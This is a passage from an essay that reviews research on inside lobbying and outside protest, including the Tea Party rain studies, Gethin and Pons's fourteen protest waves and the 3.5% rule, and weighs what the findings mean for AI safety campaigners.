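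*Lobbying strategies and success* (De Bruycker and Beyers, 2018) compared the success of inside and outside lobbying, using media coverage of 78 European Union proposals and interviews with more than 200 people who had worked on them. Neither inside nor outside lobbying was better overall. Outside lobbying succeeded when the group's position was popular in media debates and the group belonged to a coalition. An earlier summary of this research, *David and Goliath in Brussels* (De Bruycker, 2016), advised groups with unpopular positions to work behind the scenes. This evidence is limited because popularity in the media isn't the same as popularity with voters, and a group may go public *because* it can see that it is winning.

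This is fairly encouraging for campaigners who want AI safety tests, since most voters favour rules for AI, but less so for those whose demands sound strange at first.

Public conflict also seems to hurt business. *When and why does business lose*, by Dür, Bernhagen and Marshall, compares the positions of more than 1,000 organisations and companies on 70 European laws proposed between 2008 and 2010. Business did worse than citizen groups overall, but could protect its interests when few groups were fighting over a law or the European Parliament had a limited role. This looks like the opposite of what happened in Washington. But the study covers only formal proposals, so it leaves out the ideas that business had stopped earlier.

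### Whether the public gets its way

Outside campaigns usually assume that politicians respond to public opinion. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page tested this in 2014 with 1,779 survey questions about proposed changes to American policy between 1981 and 2002. They checked whether the government adopted each change within four years, and compared the outcomes with the views of middle-income and high-income people and the positions of major interest groups. Affluent people and business groups had substantial influence, but average citizens had almost none once Gilens and Page accounted for the views of the other groups.

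Critics of Gilens and Page replied that the middle class and the affluent usually want the same things, which makes it hard to separate the influence of each group. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien found in 2017 that majorities of both groups agreed on about 90% of the proposals. On the 185 where they disagreed, the affluent got their way 53% of the time and the middle class 47%. Gilens and Page can answer that people who get what they want only because richer people want it too don't have much power. Both sides may be right, because how often the middle class gets its way is a separate question from whether its preferences are the reason.

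Gilens also found that interest groups influence policy, which seems to conflict with Baumgartner's finding about resources. Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014) suggests that spending on the two sides tends to cancel out, while a few entrenched groups keep getting their way. An AI safety group that matched an AI company's lobbying budget still wouldn't have the company's existing relationships.

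In a 2003 review, the sociologist Paul Burstein found that public opinion affected policy in about three-quarters of published tests, and more strongly on issues people cared about. His 2002 review with April Linton found that parties, interest groups and movement organisations affected policy no more than half the time. Burstein later argued that published estimates for public opinion were too high, because researchers mostly study issues that are already prominent. Nobody has polled the public on most bills in Congress. A poll showing that 70% of people support AI audits is therefore weak evidence that Congress will require them, unless voters also care enough to punish a legislator who votes no.

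### Using rain to measure the effect of a rally

Large rallies tend to happen where many people already agree with the protesters, so a simple comparison between towns can't show what a rally caused. Rain can help researchers estimate a rally's effect, because it keeps people at home for reasons unrelated to politics.

In *Do Political Protests Matter*, Madestam, Shoag and colleagues (2013) used rain to study the Tea Party rallies of 15 April 2009, which drew between 440,000 and 810,000 people in 542 counties. They compared places that were equally likely to get rain that day, estimated how much rain reduced attendance, and checked whether places with smaller rallies voted differently in 2010. When an extra 0.1% of the population protested, the Republican share of the vote rose by 1.9 percentage points. Members of Congress whose districts had large rallies also voted more conservatively afterwards.

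*Do protests work*, a critical review of such studies, estimates that the Tea Party rallies produced 12.6 extra Republican votes per protester, with a standard error of 4.2, so the plausible range is about 4 to 21 votes. Few protesters can have persuaded a dozen strangers in an afternoon, and Madestam and colleagues think the rallies mattered because people met there and then formed local groups, which recruited volunteers and raised money for the next year and a half.

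This method assumes that rain doesn't affect elections in any other way. *Rain, Rain, Go Away* (Mellon, 2025) reviewed 289 studies that use weather like this, identified 194 possible violations of the assumption, and calculated that plausible ones could overturn many published results. The Tea Party study holds up better than most. If rain in April changed votes for some unrelated reason, rain on other April days should have done so too, but rain on the other dates the researchers tested never had as large an effect.

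Even if the estimate is right, AI campaigners can't expect the same results. The Tea Party mostly helped one party, so its supporters knew how to vote. A movement that wants allies in both parties can't give voters such a simple instruction. It would also need many more people. The Tax Day protests drew an average of 815 people per county, about twice as many as the biggest AI march in San Francisco, and took place in hundreds of places at once.

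### Fourteen waves of protest

Most American protests in recent years have had much smaller effects than the Tea Party's. *Social Movements and Public Opinion in the United States* (Gethin and Pons, 2024) used records of about 110,000 protests between 2017 and 2022 to identify 14 major waves, on subjects including guns, immigration and the climate. It used daily surveys with about 500,000 respondents in total, along with other polls, tweets and Google searches, to measure what changed after each wave began. It also compared counties that had more protest with those that had less.

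People tweeted and searched much more about an issue when the protests started, but their interest returned to normal within two weeks. The researchers found that nearly every wave of protest had almost no effect on policy views or voting intentions, and their samples were large enough to rule out big effects. Even the Women's March of January 2017, which drew more than four million people, didn't consistently change attitudes.

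The exception was the wave of Black Lives Matter protests after a police officer killed George Floyd in 2020. The updated version of the paper, *The Limited Effects of U.S. Protests*, adds election results and legislation, and finds that these protests increased both support for Democrats and legislative activity on race. Gethin and Pons suggest that protests have more impact when they break the usual rules, but this is a guess, because only one of the 14 waves was a clear success. The killing itself, which millions of people watched on video, may explain part of the change.

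All 14 waves were liberal, so the results may not apply to a cause that appeals to both parties. Comparing counties also misses any effect that spreads across the country through television and social media. The results don't rule out the slower process that Madestam and colleagues describe, in which a rally matters because of what its participants do over the following year. The AI marches so far have been much smaller than the smallest of the 14 waves.

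### Tactics that win attention and lose support

Omar Wasow's 2020 study of black-led protests in the 1960s found that tactics could decide whether a protest helped or hurt its cause. He compared American counties in the presidential elections of 1964, 1968 and 1972. In mostly white counties, the Democratic share of the vote rose by about 1.6 percentage points near nonviolent protests and fell by 2.2 to 5.4 points near violent ones. Newspapers tended to report on civil rights after nonviolent protests and on riots after violent ones. When police attacked peaceful marchers, coverage increased and stayed sympathetic to the marchers.

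Wasow also used rain to study the 137 violent protests that followed the murder of Martin Luther King in April 1968. He estimated that without them, the Democrat Hubert Humphrey would probably have beaten Richard Nixon that November. He could use rain only for the violent protests, so the evidence that nonviolent protest helped comes from comparing similar counties, which *Do protests work* rates as low-quality evidence of cause. The political scientist Ryan Enos warned in the Stanford Social Innovation Review against applying the findings to the present, because racial attitudes have changed and the riots of the 1960s were far more destructive than recent unrest.

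Protest can reduce support for a movement even when nobody gets hurt. For *The activist's dilemma* (2020), Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Chloe Kovacheff ran six experiments (with 3,399 participants, according to Psyciencia). People who read about blocked highways or vandalism supported the movement less than people who read about milder protests. They thought the actions immoral, felt less connection to the activists, and identified with them less. In five of the six experiments, they also supported the cause itself less. This is a worse result for activists than the surveys about Just Stop Oil, where support for the cause did not fall even though the public disliked the protesters.

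James Ozden, who co-wrote Social Change Lab's review of protest research, objects that everyone in these experiments read about a protest, whereas in reality far more people hear about a blockade than about a quiet march. Ozden, in *Feinberg et al., 2020*, argues that a disruptive protest can win less support per viewer and still do more good overall. This is true only if each viewer moves slightly towards the cause. A march that reaches 100,000 people and wins over 2% of them gains 2,000 supporters. A blockade that reaches five million gains 5,000 if it wins over 0.1%, but loses 5,000 if it puts off 0.1%. The experiments mainly show that extreme protest does worse than mild protest, which doesn't settle whether it does worse than no protest.

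An unknown movement may reasonably accept some dislike in exchange for attention. AI campaigners had a better case for doing so in 2022 than they have now, when AI is constantly in the news.

### The 3.5% rule

Activists often claim that a movement can't fail once 3.5% of the population takes part. The figure comes from Erica Chenoweth, who studied 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006 with Maria Stephan. No campaign in that data failed if its peak participation reached 3.5%. In the United States, that is about 12 million people, roughly three times the size of the first Women's March.

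Chenoweth has since warned against treating the figure as a law. Very few campaigns reached it, many succeeded with fewer people, and two in later data, in Brunei and Bahrain, passed it and failed. A movement that can attract that many people is probably already popular and well organised, and those strengths may explain its success more than the size of the crowd does.

The rule applies even less to passing a law in a democracy, because the campaigns in the data were trying to remove a government or win independence. A dictator falls when soldiers and civil servants stop obeying, and a huge crowd can persuade them to stop. An elected government that ignores a march can still count on its police and officials, and only has to face the voters at the next election. People who want a ruler gone also don't have to agree on the wording of a law, whereas an AI law needs definitions, thresholds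 and someone to enforce it, and a later Congress can repeal it.

### What the reviews leave out

Reviews that pool several studies tend to reach more favorable conclusions about protest than Gethin and Pons do. *Do protests work* combines studies of the Tea Party, the Women's March and the first Earth Day in 1970, and estimates an average gain of 1.6 percentage points in votes. For Earth Day, it has to use later support for environmental spending in place of votes. The author left out a study of Black Lives Matter because rain a month before most of the protests predicted votes almost as well as rain during them. The author is 90% confident that protest works in certain contexts, and discloses a donation to PauseAI US. Three studies are weak support for that much confidence, especially since the pool doesn't include the 14 waves of protest that Gethin and Pons studied.

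EHN's *Climate protests may shape politics more than you think* summarises a newer review of 50 studies. The review found that climate protests shifted opinion and media coverage without causing a backlash, especially when movements mixed disruptive and traditional tactics. The Climate Emergency Fund's *CEF Literature Review April 2026* cites research by Jon Agnone that linked protest to American environmental laws between 1960 and 1998. It also cites a German study in which legislators talked more about climate policy after Fridays for Future protests in their districts. The fund pays for disruptive protest, so it has an interest in results that favour protest. Social Change Lab's *Protest Outcomes Literature Review* is more cautious and rates the evidence on opinion and voting as moderate and the evidence on policy as more mixed.

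All these reviews depend on what researchers chose to study and what journals agreed to publish. A critic commenting on Social Change Lab's report *Protest movements* pointed out that even a useless tactic will appear to work in some studies. At the usual standard of statistical significance, about 50 of every 1,000 studies of it would find an effect by chance. If journals preferred those 50, a reviewer would see mostly successes. Gethin and Pons reduce this problem by reporting every major wave they could measure, which is a good reason to give their paper more weight than a collection of separate case studies.

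Researchers also mostly study large movements, because small ones leave too little data. In a 2010 review, Edwin Amenta and colleagues concluded that most studies showed the largest movements had some influence, but that the research had not established how much movements mattered. The typical protest is small and has never appeared in a study, so findings about the civil rights movement may not apply to a dozen people protesting outside an AI company's office.

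Amenta's work on American pensions suggests that the best tactic depends on who is in power. A movement may only need to show that it has members when politicians and officials are already sympathetic, but it has to threaten the politicians' seats when they are hostile. This may be why British AI advisers have achieved a lot with quiet help while American ones have found access easy to lose.

### How the routes can help each other

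Campaigners often argue that inside and outside strategies work best together. Outside pressure makes politicians want to act on a problem, and insiders can offer the workable legal text that a crowd can't write. Busy politicians will usually ignore such a text until someone makes the problem urgent. California's SB 53 came about through roughly this combination.

Pressure also helps insiders to bargain, because a company will accept more if the alternative is worse. Suppose a strict law would cost an AI company $100 million, and its safety staff propose a voluntary audit scheme that would make the law less likely. The most the company should be willing to pay for the scheme is:

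(chance of the law without the scheme − chance with the scheme) × cost of the law

| Situation | Chance without the scheme | Chance with the scheme | Most the company should pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| No campaign | 10% | 5% | $5 million |
| Strong campaign that the scheme would satisfy | 50% | 10% | $40 million |
| Strong campaign that would continue anyway | 50% | 45% | $5 million |

In this invented example, pressure alone isn't enough. The campaign in the last row is as strong as the one in the second, but the staff can get no more than they could without a campaign, because giving in would barely reduce the company's risk. A group that will never be satisfied can still help pass the strict law, but a campaign can improve a voluntary deal only if at least some campaigners, or the politicians they influence, are willing to accept it.

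There is little direct evidence for the partnership. De Bruycker and Beyers found that coalitions helped outside lobbying, but a coalition of public campaigners isn't the same as dividing the work between insiders and outsiders. The review of climate protests found that mixed tactics did well, though movements able to use several tactics are probably stronger to begin with. The experiments on radical flanks measure public support for moderates, not whether moderates get better terms in a negotiation.

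### How they can get in each other's way

Insiders need their colleagues to trust them with information, and managers who suspect that a safety researcher is helping a campaign will share less. Researchers can also lose their jobs over such a suspicion, whether or not it is correct. In October 2026 OpenAI fired the safety researchers Balesni, Korbak and Wang after suspecting them of passing secrets to an outside researcher.

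The two groups can also confuse the people they want to persuade. If one expert tells a senator that audits are essential and another says they are only for show, the senator's easiest response is to wait. Baumgartner's results suggest that policymakers usually wait anyway, so mixed messages mostly help people who like the current rules. Allies can avoid this without making identical demands. For example, a group that wants a pause can say that audits are worth having but aren't enough.

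Companies sometimes deliberately divide their critics. In 1991 Ronald Duchin, an American public relations consultant, told a meeting of cattle ranchers to sort activists into radicals, opportunists, idealists and realists. He recommended working with the realists and teaching the idealists to become realists, which would leave the radicals isolated and without credibility. An AI company can do the same by citing its safety team, or a moderate nonprofit that endorsed a weak bill, as proof that its other critics are unreasonable. Insiders can make this harder by saying publicly what a deal leaves out and refusing to criticise peaceful protesters on the company's behalf.
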